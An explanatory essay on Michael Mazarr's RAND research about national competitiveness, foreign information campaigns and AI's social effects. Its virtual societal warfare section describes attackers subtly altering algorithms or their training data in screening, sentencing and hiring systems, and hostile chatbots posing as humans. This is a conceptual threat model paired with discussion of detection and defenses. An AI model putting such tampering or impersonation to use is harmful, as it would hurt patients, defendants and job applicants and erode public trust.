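# Michael Mazarr on AI, strategic competition and the foundations of national power

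## Mazarr's career and his theory of why nations succeed

Michael J. Mazarr is an American political scientist who studies defense policy and long rivalries between great powers. He works at RAND, a nonprofit policy research institute that does much of its security research for the US government. He argues that the outcome of such rivalries depends mainly on the qualities of the societies involved and less on weapons, victories in particular wars or any single technology. He seeks to explain national competitiveness, meaning a nation's ability to hold or gain advantage over rivals across decades in wealth, technology, military strength and influence. Since about 2024 he has applied the argument to artificial intelligence. In RAND's *How Societies Can Succeed in the AI Era*, he suggests that the nations best able to handle social shocks may be the ones that thrive.

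Mazarr holds a doctorate in public policy from the University of Maryland. He has been a senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and president of the Stimson Center, both policy institutes in Washington. He was also a special assistant to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, and a professor and associate dean at the National War College, which teaches strategy to rising officers. He joined RAND in October 2014. Earlier, as a congressional aide, he did defense work and wrote speeches for Dave McCurdy, a moderate Democrat who chaired the Democratic Leadership Council, a group that tried to pull the party toward the center. In the Niskanen Center's *Michael Mazarr on American decline and possible revival* (2022), a podcast interview, he said that two of the council's causes, national service and cutting bureaucracy,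 recur in his later work on competitiveness.

### The 2022 study

The fullest statement of the theory is *The Societal Foundations of National Competitiveness*, a 419-page report that Mazarr published through RAND in 2022. The Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's in-house think tank, commissioned it. A net assessment compares the United States with a rival in some area, such as air defense, and this line of work was eventually meant to compare American and Chinese society as a whole. Mazarr told the Niskanen Center that national security officials tend to treat competition as a matter of weapons budgets and reshored technology. The office's director, James Baker, wanted to look at the social qualities that produce growth and technology.

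The work took 15 months. Mazarr wrote the report himself, with background research from about half a dozen RAND colleagues and about eight outside historians. The team began with comparative histories of why nations rise and fall, and listed the causes that earlier scholars had proposed: institutions (Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson), energy (Ian Morris), and ideas and cultural values (David Landes and Joel Mokyr). They then checked whether each factor was present in 12 case studies, from ancient Rome to the present United States, and looked for recent empirical research on the factors that remained, such as whether inequality slows growth. They tried for a long time to quantify the historical cases but gave up because the data were too poor, so the report contains no index or scores.

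The team also needed a way to measure success. In *What Makes a Power Great: The Real Drivers of Rise and Fall* (2022), his *Foreign Affairs* essay on the study, Mazarr uses absolute measures, such as how long a nation lasts and how well it provides security and prosperity, and relative ones, such as whether it wins its rivalries. He rejects economic growth and innovation as measures because both are products of the deeper qualities he is looking for.

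The team claims to have established a "demonstrated causal association" between certain qualities and success. In *The Sources of Societal Competitiveness* (2022), a summary of the study, Mazarr defines this as a causal tie that does not hold in every case and is hard to measure, but that appears as a consistent pattern across several kinds of evidence. The standard is loose because it allows exceptions without limiting their number. It also gives no size for any effect, so nobody could use it to work out how much a given fall in social mobility would harm a country. In the full report, Mazarr is suitably modest and says he finds "some causal relationship" in most of the case studies.

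### The seven characteristics

National ambition and will covers a drive to learn, build and achieve at home and a desire to shape events abroad. Mazarr and his team found no nation or empire that rose to global predominance and stayed dynamic for long without some form of it. A unified national identity is people's sense that they belong to one nation and owe it something. Britain and Meiji Japan, the modernizing Japanese state of the late 19th century, are examples of nations that benefited from one, while the Ottoman and Austro-Hungarian empires were hurt by fractured identities. Shared opportunity is how far all of a nation's people can work, advance and contribute, whatever their family, class, sex or ethnicity. Rome opened citizenship to conquered peoples and gave freed slaves significant social roles, and in *What Makes a Power Great* Mazarr credits that policy with economic and military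 advantages.

An active state is a competent government that invests in the nation's capabilities without trying to run the whole economy. The usual example is DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, whose programs contributed to the internet and GPS. Effective institutions are the public and private bodies through which a society gets things done. Mazarr contrasts Britain's parliament, financial sector and navy, which helped the country rise, with the corrupt and ineffective institutions of the late Soviet Union.

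A learning and adapting society looks for new ideas and adopts the better ones. Meiji Japan, for example, sent a significant share of its senior officials abroad for a year and a half to bring back lessons. Diversity and pluralism means that people vary in background, training and outlook, and that several centers of power share authority. In his interview with the Niskanen Center, Mazarr gives the example of American federalism, in which one state tries a new policy on homelessness or medical care and others copy it if it works.

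The evidence for these seven is uneven. Economists have measured how institutions and opportunity affect growth and innovation in modern countries. The case for ambition rests mostly on history. Mazarr admits that, for national identity, the team was "searching around the edges for proxy things."

Any of the seven can do harm in excess. Too much ambition leads to overreach, a common route to imperial decline. A strong identity can become orthodoxy, and an active state can become a controlling one. Mazarr considers too much ambition more dangerous than too much shared opportunity, but he wants balance in all seven. He also thinks the greatest advantage comes from combining them. Effective institutions protect opportunity, for example, and opportunity has its full value only with some pluralism. In decline, problems reinforce one another in the same way. People lose faith in institutions, their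 politics turns to extremes, and the institutions get worse.

Mazarr calls the combination of qualities he finds most consistently among successful nations the "Renaissance spirit." A society with this spirit is open, tolerant and curious, and has a strong sense of mission. People from many backgrounds can offer their talents, supported by working institutions and an active state. It also needs a public-spirited elite, because institutions lose legitimacy when the people who run them turn to rent-seeking, which means taking income through privilege instead of producing anything. The name comes from the Italian city-states, and *What Makes a Power Great* closes with their decline. Mazarr attributes that decline to a failure of will in societies whose elites had come to care above all for power and profit.

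### The study's assessment of the United States

Mazarr estimates that nine tenths of the work went into identifying the characteristics and one tenth into applying them to the United States. He calls the U.S. findings partial and preliminary.

| Characteristic | US standing in 2022 | Marked as a greatest risk |
|---|---|---|
| National ambition and will | Weakening faith in the national project; mixed signs of ambition at home | Yes |
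| Unified national identity | Growing fragmentation and polarization | Yes |
| Shared opportunity | Social mobility persists but has slowed since the mid-20th century; rising inequality | Yes |
| An active state | Significant investment in some areas, such as research; gridlock on many issues | No |
| Effective institutions | Good world rankings; declining legitimacy and bureaucratic barriers to innovation | No |
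| A learning and adapting society | High by world standards but stagnating; corruption of the information environment | Yes |
| Diversity and pluralism | Resilient levels of both; incomplete use of policy experiments | No |

Mazarr's warning about opportunity has the strongest evidence. The economist Raj Chetty and his collaborators found that 90 percent of Americans born in 1940 out-earned their parents, while only half of today's young adults do. His evidence on ambition comes from polls. In a 2019 Eurasia Group Foundation survey, 55 percent of Americans aged 18 to 29 did not think the country was exceptional, compared with 25 percent of those over 60. He grants that belief in American exceptionalism is not the same as ambition. A gap between age groups in a single year also does not show a decline, since young people may always have been more doubtful. His evidence on identity is polling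 and the tendency of people to move near others who share their views. His main worry about learning is misinformation and a fragmented news media.

ITIF, a technology policy institute, put the conclusion more starkly than the summary does. In the notes to its podcast *Seven Ways Nations Attain and Keep National Competitiveness* (2022), it described the United States as lacking "most if not all" of the characteristics. Mazarr sees signs of stagnation in all seven, but he also says the country retains relatively high social mobility, political pluralism and a good deal of ambition. He told the Niskanen Center that better public policy would solve most American problems, if the country could find the will to adopt it.

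### The demands of an era

Mazarr presents the seven characteristics as sources of success in almost any period. They don't by themselves explain why a nation strong in them can lose its lead. The second phase of what became a three-year project, described in RAND's *National Dynamism*, examined this question among others. In *The Emerging Competitive Paradigm*, Mazarr, Dale-Huang and Sargent (2024) explain it with the idea of a competitive paradigm, meaning the demands that a historical era places on nations, which favor some kinds of society over others.

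Britain is their clearest case. In 1880 it scored 87 on an industrialization scale that sets its 1900 level at 100, while the United States scored 38, Germany 25 and Japan 9. Britain's society, with its entrepreneurs and small firms, suited the early Industrial Revolution much better than the next phase of mass production and science-based industry, in which the United States and Germany overtook it. The three authors conclude that a leading nation usually fails when the paradigm changes, and that the nations that thrive in the new one often do so by luck, because their society happens to fit it.

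To fit an era, a nation must do well at its main ways of creating wealth and technology. It must also have a social contract, an implicit bargain over rights, benefits and duties, that its people accept as fair. The authors think the second requirement will matter more in the period to about 2050. They call the coming paradigm a "governance revolution" because the large bureaucracies of the industrial age are losing their capacity to solve problems, while threats such as pandemics, extreme weather and financial crises demand more of them. Governance here includes companies and civic groups as well as the state. It is effective when it makes measurable progress on a problem, experts and the public can see that progress, it remains accountable, and it considers the long term. The authors decline to call the period "the AI age," though they expect nations that lag badly in AI to suffer.

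The evidence for a decline in governance is mixed, as Mazarr and his colleagues acknowledge. The World Bank's widely cited governance indicators show no clear trend across countries between 1996 and 2021. They rely instead on growing administrative costs, falling trust, rising public debt and a list of problems that governments have failed to fix, which together make the thesis plausible. Part of their argument is that demands on government have grown, which could make it fall short even if its quality stayed constant. Their other claim, that capacity itself is shrinking, needs better support than polls. They describe their overall reading as a research-based but subjective judgment, and their account of what it takes to fit a paradigm as a hypothesis.

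The 2024 paper also loosens part of the earlier theory. In 2022 Mazarr found that openness and pluralism were part of the most successful recipe. He and his coauthors now allow that a nation may need neither democracy nor fully free markets, but it would need access to international networks, room for some uncontrolled experiment, capital for new technology and effective, transparent institutions. China therefore has a conceivable route to success that the Soviet Union never had, although Mazarr and his coauthors think Xi Jinping's recentralization and confrontational nationalism may close it off.

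### Questions about the method

Criticism of the project has so far focused more on its premise than its method. In a companion report on national renewal, Mazarr, Sweijs and Tapia (2024) concluded that the United States has all the preconditions for renewal but no widely shared recognition of its problems. A writer for Reason, a libertarian magazine, complained that RAND took American decline for granted and mocked "the hubris of experts who see opportunity in a crisis." The 2022 study raises harder questions, starting with its choice of cases.

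Twelve cases are few, but which cases a researcher picks matters more than how many. Social scientists used to think that a handful of cases could never support a causal claim, because it cannot establish a regularity. Plümper, Troeger and Neumayer note in *Case selection and causal inferences in qualitative comparative research* (2019) that the dominant understanding of causality has since changed. Mazarr draws lessons from losers as well as winners, including Habsburg Spain, the Ottoman Empire and the Soviet Union, but these were all great powers once. If every great power had ambition, ambition may be necessary for greatness, but it still might do little to improve a nation's chances. To find out, one would have to count the ambitious nations that never rose. Hindsight is also a problem, since a historian who knows that Rome won will easily see Roman ambition everywhere.

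Mazarr discusses societies that have many of the right qualities but do not lead the world. In *What Makes a Power Great*, he writes that the Netherlands and Singapore are too small, and that Sweden and South Korea lack the drive for global leadership. Athens is a more awkward case for him, because the essay opens with it as the restless, inventive society that threatened to supplant Sparta, and Athens lost the war. Mazarr blames a plague and the disastrous invasion of Sicily, and counts the city's lasting cultural influence in its favor. Each of these explanations is reasonable, but allowing all of them makes his theory difficult to prove wrong.

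The rule about balance makes the theory even harder to test. A historian can credit ambition when a nation prospers and blame too much ambition when it overreaches and falls. Unless someone sets the right amount before looking at the outcome, no case can count against the characteristic. The definitions are also loose enough that Victorian Britain and modern Japan, both ethnically homogeneous, count as diverse because of their political and commercial variety. Mazarr is modest about the final list. He told the Niskanen Center that it is "somewhat subjective," that he meant it to start a debate, and that he would be content for someone to remove a characteristic on good historical evidence. Some of the narrower claims can be tested. For example, evidence that social mobility has no effect on growth would remove one argument for shared opportunity. But such tests only cover growth, and the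 link between growth and winning a rivalry still depends on the historical cases.

The last difficulty is that Mazarr says he did not rank the United States against its competitors, yet the report's abstract does. It states that the country still reflects many of the characteristics, and their combined effect, "more than any other large country in the world." The *Foreign Affairs* essay also compares the United States directly with China. It lists China's strengths as ambition, unity, an active state and high public trust, as measured by a 2022 online survey. The weaknesses it lists are growing inequality, a rank of 106th out of 153 countries on gender equality, lower scores than America's on the World Bank's governance indicators and a state that has become "hyperactive."

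These indicators were chosen one at a time, and the essay offers no rule for weighing them against each other. The rivals also disagree about the weights. According to RAND's *How U.S. Rivals Think About Competitive Advantage* (2024), Beijing and Moscow have a narrower recipe for success that relies on nationalism and centralized authority. Mazarr's history gives good reason to study Chinese and American society before predicting the outcome from their arsenals. It does not yet show which society is more competitive. That would take a comparison that the Office of Net Assessment had set as a goal but left for later.

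## Social manipulation and attacks on a society's information

In his 2022 assessment of the United States, Mazarr named the corruption of the information environment as a threat to the country's ability to learn and adapt. He had already led two RAND studies of how a rival could cause such damage on purpose, both published in 2019 and sponsored by the Office of Net Assessment. One covers what Russia and China were doing at the time, and the other covers what an attacker could do to a society that runs on databases, algorithms and connected devices.

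### Russian and Chinese practice

For *Hostile Social Manipulation* (2019), Mazarr, Casey and colleagues reviewed public evidence in English, Russian and Chinese, and interviewed experts on Russian disinformation and people who had taken part in it. They define hostile social manipulation as the systematic creation and spread of information to harm another country by affecting its people's beliefs, attitudes and behavior. The definition depends more on purpose than on method. It covers a hacker who steals a politician's emails in order to publish them, but not one who shuts down a power station, because any effect on public attitudes is then a by-product. It also excludes economic sanctions and secret payments to political parties, which states often use alongside information campaigns.

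In the United States, Russia used political advertisements on Facebook, state-owned broadcasters, the timed release of stolen documents and automated accounts that posted thousands of tweets. Responsibility is hard to establish because some of the people involved worked under state direction, while others had only the state's support or encouragement. In a press release on the RAND study *Hostile Social Manipulation by Russia and China* (2019), Mazarr said that the evidence often points to Russian sponsorship but rarely proves it. China promoted its official narratives through websites and social media and had reportedly begun to spread fabrications. Its intelligence services used LinkedIn to gather information and approach key individuals. Both governments believe that they are in an information war that the West started.

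Mazarr and colleagues distinguish a campaign's outputs, such as posts, clicks and likes, from its outcomes, meaning changes in attitudes or behavior. They found a great deal of data on outputs and almost none on outcomes. For example, one analysis of the 2017 Catalan separatist crisis claimed that 97 percent of more than 5 million messages came from Russian and Venezuelan accounts. Even if that figure is right, it does not show whether the messages changed anyone's mind in Catalonia.

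The authors conclude that the campaigns had so far produced "relatively marginal effects" and that Moscow and Beijing might have a less coherent strategy than most people assumed. Manipulators mostly exploited existing grievances. Inflated claims about Russian and Chinese activity may have helped the two governments more than the activity itself did. The research suggests that Russian officials judge a campaign partly by the uproar it causes.

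The authors nevertheless write that Russia's tools could have significant and perhaps decisive effects on elections. Their evidence on outcomes does not support this. They leave open whether Russia determined the result of the 2016 US election, and they doubt that anyone could ever settle the question because so many things affect a vote. Russia's tools could decide a close election, since a small effect would be enough, but so could almost any other influence.

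### Virtual societal warfare

Mazarr, Bauer and colleagues argue in *The Emerging Risk of Virtual Societal Warfare* (2019) that there is a growing opportunity to attack the information systems a society needs in order to function. Such attacks fall between propaganda, which works on beliefs, and classic cyberattacks, which use networks to damage physical targets. "Virtual societal warfare" is their term for a gradual, persistent campaign that can include all three, except for large-scale attacks on physical infrastructure. An attacker might combine disinformation with fabricated video, corrupted databases and tampering with the programs that approve loans or diagnose disease. The main goal is often to cause confusion and a loss of confidence in institutions. Attackers have a reason to prefer this to physical destruction, which is more likely to bring retaliation.

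Social manipulation targets trust because modern societies depend on it heavily. The sociologist Anthony Giddens argued that people in such societies must rely on technical systems they neither understand nor control. Mazarr and colleagues also cite research that links high trust to effective government, civic engagement and economic growth. When trust is low, people have to spell out many more details of their business and political dealings. They may also keep trusting their own group but stop trusting everyone else. Mazarr and colleagues believe Russia encouraged this when it helped both sides in American disputes over race and class.

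The authors surveyed nine technologies and gave the most space to synthetic media, meaning audio, images and video that software generates. Adobe had shown a program that could imitate a voice from a 20-minute recording, and the firm Lyrebird needed only one minute. For images, researchers were using generative adversarial networks, in which one program makes pictures and improves by trying to fool a second program that judges whether they look real. Convincing fakes also let people dismiss genuine recordings as fabrications.

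Once AI could imitate human conversation closely and at very little cost, hostile chatbots could argue with people on social media while passing for human. Algorithms already helped decide who got parole, loans and jobs, and an attacker could alter either the programs or the data they learned from. Connected devices, from medical sensors to cars and traffic lights, would give attackers more points of entry.

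Someone attacking such a system would first choose a target that many people depend on and few understand. The attacker would then get into the program or its data and make a change small enough to pass for an ordinary error. Bad results build up for weeks or months, and the victims see only the usual failings of a complicated system. Even if someone discovers the tampering, the attacker gains, because people begin to doubt systems that nobody has tampered with. A state can also leave the work to private hackers, which makes the state harder to identify and punish.

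Mazarr and colleagues illustrate this with a scenario set in 2026, when hospitals, courts and employers have handed many decisions to algorithms. Hackers who call themselves "tuners" make slight changes to these programs. One change makes a cancer-screening program produce thousands of false-positive diagnoses. Another reverses a sentencing program's advice, so that first-time offenders with good prospects of reform get long sentences and likely reoffenders get short ones. A third makes a hiring program exclude minority candidates. In their other two scenarios, convincing fakes destroy agreement about basic facts, and people retreat into closed groups with their own versions of events. Mazarr and colleagues stress that none of the three scenarios is a prediction and that the dates are somewhat arbitrary.

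Security firms in the scenario have proven only several dozen cases of tampering, though people believe there are thousands. Because many of the programs learned their rules from data, even the programmers can't explain some of the results. Other companies keep their methods secret, which feeds conspiracy theories. Public confidence falls in all automated decisions, including those no one has tampered with.

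The cancer example also shows a limit on this kind of attack. Every screening test raises some false alarms, so one wrong result would look normal, but a hospital that compares its screening results with later biopsies would notice thousands. A smaller change would be harder to detect but would also harm fewer people and cause less alarm. The scenario assumes a good deal of both damage and concealment, although the attacker has to trade one against the other. Such an attack would be most plausible where nobody checks decisions against later outcomes. Hiring is a better target than screening in this respect, since an employer seldom learns how a rejected candidate would have performed.

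### Proposed defenses

The authors propose six lines of defense but advise governments to go slowly, because researchers know so little about what works:

- fund research, and give researchers access to the platforms' data under suitable controls
- prepare the public for manipulation before it happens
- press social media companies to fix a few specific problems within two to three years
- build new institutions that people of different views can trust to sort true reports from false ones
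- work toward international norms against virtual attacks
- study the weaknesses of AI, virtual reality and automated decisions before societies come to depend on them

The second proposal has some experimental support. Sander van der Linden and colleagues found that a message about the scientific consensus on climate change lost its effect when people also saw misinformation, but kept more of it when the message came with a warning about such misinformation. Mazarr and colleagues also point to training programs in Ukraine and Finland, but they doubt whether such training works on a large scale.

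The authors are wary of letting governments decide what is true, because whoever holds that power will eventually use it against inconvenient facts. An official judge of accuracy might well have blocked the Washington Post's Watergate stories, which relied on anonymous sources and which the White House called fabrications. A ban on false reports would also miss much propaganda. Much of what the Russian broadcaster RT did before the 2016 election was highlight stories that had already appeared on Breitbart and similar American sites. The authors do not expect public debate to be free of falsehood, and they note that democracies have always managed despite it. They hope for a balance in which no single influence dominates and people can usually identify disinformation.

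Most of these proposals deal with messages, although the authors' main warning is about systems. Only the last directly addresses tampering with algorithms and devices, and it essentially calls for more study. Regular audits of automated decisions would be an obvious addition, since they could catch an altered screening program whether an enemy or a programming mistake altered it. Mazarr returns to the information environment in his 2026 advice on AI.

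### The forecasts and the evidence of harm

The technology forecasts have held up unevenly. Synthetic media arrived roughly on schedule. Mazarr and his coauthors quote a 2017 estimate by the analyst Gregory Allen that fake audio would fool an untrained ear within one or two years, and today anyone can clone a voice or generate a realistic video with consumer software. They were more cautious about conversational AI. They noted that companies were struggling to build a chatbot that could schedule a meeting, and warned against exaggerating the pace of AI over the next decade. Their scenario set in 2026 was more accurate than their survey of the technology, because it has people using chatbots as counselors, coaches, tutors and friends, as many now do.

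Other forecasts overestimated the pace of change. The authors expected more than a trillion connected devices within a decade, but there are tens of billions today. They cited a projection of 55 million virtual reality headsets in active use in the United States by 2022, and headsets are still a niche product. They also wrote that large-scale invasions had become "mostly a thing of the past," but Russia launched one against Ukraine in 2022.

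No attack like the scenario's wave of altered algorithms has come to light. This is only weak evidence against the idea, since such an attack depends on staying hidden, but it means the most original part of the 2019 work still rests on reasoning about what is possible.

Chatbots that can hold a real conversation make persuasion a more serious concern than it was in 2019, but how well they persuade in an experiment does not establish how much they change a society. Researchers can randomly assign people to talk with a chatbot about a political issue and compare their opinions with a control group's. This measures persuasion well among people who have agreed to take part and are paying attention. A foreign campaign has to reach people who never asked to hear from it and compete with everything else they read, and any change of opinion must last until they vote or act.

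Mazarr and colleagues give several reasons to expect social manipulation to lose much of its effect. Core political beliefs are hard to change, people listen more to those they already trust, and the link between attitudes and behavior can be weak. But a claim has more effect when people hear it repeatedly from several sources, and software can supply any number of apparent sources cheaply. An attacker also may not need to persuade a majority. In one scenario, Mazarr and colleagues suggest that turning 30 percent of the population against a policy could be enough to defeat it in a country with two deadlocked parties.

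Much of the evidence in the two reports supports the skeptical view that these campaigns change few minds. A Pew Research Center study found that Americans' knowledge of public affairs changed little between 1989 and 2007, while cable news and the internet transformed the media. Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found that polarization was as great or greater among older Americans, who are less likely to use social media heavily, which is the opposite of what one would expect if social media were the main cause. Both findings suggest that the online information environment influences the public less than many people fear, though neither is about foreign campaigns in particular.

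Mazarr's best reply is that damage to trust is a different kind of harm. A person can keep every political opinion and still stop believing election officials, doctors or the courts, and studies that look only for changed votes would miss this. But trust in American institutions has fallen for many reasons, and Mazarr and his coauthors discuss poor government performance, inequality and partisan division. A national poll can't separate the effect of a foreign campaign from the effects of these other causes. Researchers would need a narrower comparison. For example, they could survey patients of a hospital that suffered tampering and patients of a similar hospital that did not, both before and after the news came out.

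Even that comparison would mix the effect of the attack with the effect of publicity about it. People who hear that an enemy may have corrupted any video, database or diagnosis may lose confidence even if no attack has taken place. Officials who warn the public about virtual societal warfare therefore risk causing some of the harm they want to prevent, especially when they can't say which systems are safe.

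## How AI could strengthen or weaken a nation's society

Mazarr's 2019 studies dealt with deliberate damage by an enemy, but in RAND's *A New Age of Nations* (2026) he considers what AI could do to a society without an enemy's involvement. He examines how AI might strengthen or weaken each of the seven characteristics from his 2022 study. He argues that success in the AI era is primarily a social challenge. According to RAND's *AI and Global Power* (2026), a newsletter about the paper, the leading countries "will not merely have the best AI models" but will also work to make their societies more competitive.

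Mazarr expects AI to have large social effects because it is a general-purpose technology, one with uses across most of an economy. He said on a RAND podcast (2026) that electricity changed some industries enormously but did not revolutionize education. AI could change nearly every field at once. Manufacturers already use it to raise productivity, universities are rethinking how they teach, and in medicine it affects how treatments are discovered and how doctors and patients relate to each other.

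### The comparison with the Industrial Revolution

French scientists contributed as much as British ones to many industrial-era innovations, but Britain became the leader. Mazarr credits British society, which was more open to entrepreneurs, gave investors more private capital to draw on, and had networks of engineers who experimented with the new machines. Britain then spent 50 to 75 years on reforms of child labor, working conditions, the environment and politics. Mazarr concludes that the first countries to get a technology do not necessarily prosper most 50 years later. He sees the same pattern in the Cold War. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, many people thought it was pulling ahead in basic science, but the more open and adaptable societies of the United States and its allies prevailed.

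The comparison with France is good evidence that strong science is not enough for industrial leadership. It is weaker evidence that society matters more than technology, because Britain led in technology. British workshops built the first practical steam engines and the machines that spun cotton. A leading AI model is a working product, so it resembles those machines more than the science behind them. One could therefore argue that Britain won because it had the best machines, and that its society helps explain why it had them.

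Britain and France differed in more than their openness to entrepreneurs. The economic historian Robert Allen has argued that cheap coal and high wages made it profitable to build labor-saving machines in Britain. France had a revolution in 1789 and then more than two decades of war. With only two countries to compare, nobody can separate the effect of openness to entrepreneurs from the effects of coal, wages and revolution. The Cold War example has a similar problem, since the United States and its allies were much richer than the Soviet bloc from the start.

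The timing of the reforms is also a problem for Mazarr's argument. He places them between the 1830s and the end of the century, when Britain already had its lead, so they can't explain how it gained that lead. They didn't preserve it either, since the United States and Germany still overtook Britain, as Mazarr and colleagues describe. The reforms made many lives better and may have prevented serious unrest, but it is hard to show that they made Britain more competitive. A better test would follow many countries that adopted the same technology at about the same time. AI may eventually provide one, because Mazarr expects a wide range of countries to have access to it.

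### Ambition and opportunity

Mazarr uses China as an example of how AI can raise a nation's ambition. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model that came close to some of the leading American ones, writers there responded with an outpouring of national pride and took it as a sign that the country's scientific ambitions were coming true. Mazarr thinks AI could raise ambition wherever people see their businesses become more productive and their children do better at school.

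The corresponding loss is what Mazarr calls cognitive offloading. The term usually means letting a tool do part of one's thinking, but he also applies it to people who lose their drive because they expect AI to take their jobs or take control of society. A country could then grow richer and stronger because AI had empowered a small number of its people, while most others lost ambition.

Pride after one product launch is weak evidence of lasting ambition. American companies make many of the leading AI models, but in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll published in October, AP-NORC found that 64 percent of US adults thought AI was developing too fast and only 8 percent too slowly. A person can hold that view and still be ambitious, but the poll suggests that a technical lead does not by itself make a nation enthusiastic about AI.

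The evidence for offloading is better. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes an experiment in which Bastani and colleagues gave high school students unrestricted access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model. The students solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams without the model. A version that gave only the kind of guidance a tutor would give avoided this harm. The experiment measured skill and not ambition, but it supports Mazarr's view that AI's effect depends on how people choose to design and use it.

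Mazarr thinks AI's effect on shared opportunity also depends on how it is used. It can replace workers and make it seem that nobody can get ahead any more, or it can act as a "co-pilot" that helps workers do more. Early evidence gives some support to the fear that AI will replace workers. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026), the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. AI may not explain the whole gap, because industries such as software also had ordinary business reasons to hire fewer people after 2022.

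Even a gap limited to young workers matters for Mazarr's argument, because people use the skills they learn in their first jobs to get better ones. It also complicates his contrast between assisting workers and replacing them, because a tool that makes an experienced programmer much more productive may also remove the employer's reason to hire a beginner.

### Learning and the evidence from schools

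Mazarr says a learning and adapting society is "sort of my favorite" of the seven characteristics. AI could help people learn and speed up research, but it could also do their thinking for them. He considers education the issue most ready for action, because a better-informed public would also have more ambition and opportunity. Three randomized trials reported in 2026 found very different effects of AI tutors on students.

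Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports the most encouraging result, from a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms at 12 junior secondary schools. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly assigned half the classrooms to use Guided Learning, a tutoring feature of Google's Gemini, in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. In those lessons, the teacher set the goals, students worked in pairs with the tutor, and the class then discussed what it had learned. Scores in these classrooms rose by 0.258 standard deviations relative to the others, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The researchers equate this to more than a year of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries.

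The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. Google was testing its own product, though it registered its plan in advance and hired an outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, to write and run the tests. Teachers in both groups had the same training, but the classrooms with the tutor also got devices and a new lesson structure, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the AI.

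Oreopoulos and Low ran a longer trial, over two school years, in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. They randomly assigned some grades to use Khan Academy, a math practice website, and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during daily remedial sessions. The other grades kept their usual lessons, which included practice software without a conversational tutor. The program raised scores by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, and Oreopoulos and Low note that Khan Academy produces similar gains without AI.

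Students had the tutor on screen but rarely used it. Nearly all tried it at least once, but the median student wrote to it on only a third of practice days and in 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Just 14.5 percent of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news outlet, that the tutor is ready for a "keen, engaged student," but that most students don't use it that way.

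*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 30 instructors at a US university. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course. Grades are a less uniform measure than the common tests in the school trials, because they can also reflect how an instructor marks, but the fall is large enough to be hard to dismiss.

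The trials differ in too many ways to say exactly why their results differ. The students were of different ages and in different countries, and the alternative to the tutor was probably weaker in Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce. One plausible reason is that teachers in Sierra Leone built lessons around the tutor, while students in Tennessee had to decide to ask for help. This fits Mazarr's argument that access to the technology is not enough.

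The Sierra Leone results are less encouraging for shared opportunity. The benefit was 0.195 larger for each standard deviation in a student's starting level in mathematics. By that estimate, a student who began one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06. Google acknowledges that new classroom technology often widens gaps between students and says that better models alone won't fix this. A country could therefore use AI to raise its average level of learning and still leave its weaker students further behind.

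### Identity, institutions and pluralism

Pride in a national achievement like DeepSeek's could strengthen both shared identity and ambition. For the United States, Mazarr worries more about the opposite effect. Most people understand AI much less well than their ancestors understood a railroad engine, and they expect it to threaten their jobs. He compares the resulting sense of lost control to the mood in Britain behind Brexit, whose supporters promised to "take back control" by leaving the European Union. When California universities tried to require the use of AI, some students objected to the electricity and water it consumes.

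Mazarr predicts that AI will deepen existing divisions. So far, though, Americans largely share an unease about AI, and it divides the two parties less than most big issues do. AP-NORC found that majorities of both parties thought AI was developing too fast. That agreement could weaken once politicians propose specific policies, or once some groups gain from AI and others lose.

AI could improve institutions by shifting power toward the people who deal with them. Mazarr imagines a citizen who uses it to find the relevant law and win a dispute with a local agency. AI could also shift power toward the institutions, and he thinks many Americans already feel powerless when dealing with the tax authorities, large companies and the courts. The agency in his example can use AI too, which makes the example less reassuring. If it answers every well-argued complaint with a well-argued refusal, both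 sides will produce more paperwork and the citizen may be no better off. Citizens would gain more from AI that explained the agency's decisions or made them faster, but the agency would have to change how it works.

An active state could use AI to provide better services, but only if officials understand it well enough to buy it, supervise it and notice its mistakes. Mazarr says many members of Congress are still educating themselves. AI could weaken pluralism if a few companies or officials gain most of the new power. But cheap AI tools could spread power more widely by helping small firms and civic groups do work that once needed a large staff.

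### Agency as the central test

Mazarr judges all of these effects by whether AI increases citizens' agency, meaning their ability to act and to influence what happens to them. Most of the seven characteristics work through people. For example, ambition depends on people believing their efforts can matter, and institutions stay legitimate only if citizens think they have some influence over them. A country where AI empowers only a few people could do well in growth and military strength in the short term. According to Mazarr's theory, it would also be losing the qualities that produce long-term success, and the usual measures of national power would not show the loss.

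Mazarr wants Americans to *feel* that AI has enhanced their agency, but people can feel more capable while they lose control, as when someone accepts a chatbot's fluent advice without checking it. RAND's *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* defines agency more by who makes decisions than by how people feel. It describes three ways for people to lose agency: fewer humans hold decision-making roles, AI systems gain the power to make decisions, or AI systems determine which options reach the humans who decide. In the worst case, a single small coalition decides everything. RAND recommends "agency evaluations" to track such changes, and Mazarr's argument would be easier to test with them than with opinion polls.

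The agency test also fits democracies better than it fits Mazarr's general theory. He and his coauthors allowed in 2024 that a nation might compete successfully without democracy. DeepSeek's release stirred pride in China, where citizens have little say over how the state uses AI. If China can gain ambition from AI without giving its citizens more agency, then agency may be essential to a good society but not to a competitive one. Mazarr could reply that such ambition does not last, as the Soviet case suggests, but testing that reply would require evidence from China over the next few decades.

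### Reform from below

Mazarr recommends that governments build their own competence in AI and combine its use with reforms that cut bureaucracy. He wants AI and targeted laws to improve the information environment. He supports AI applications that widen opportunity and wants AI skills to spread throughout society. RAND quotes his conclusion that "rare and Herculean things have become necessary" for the United States.

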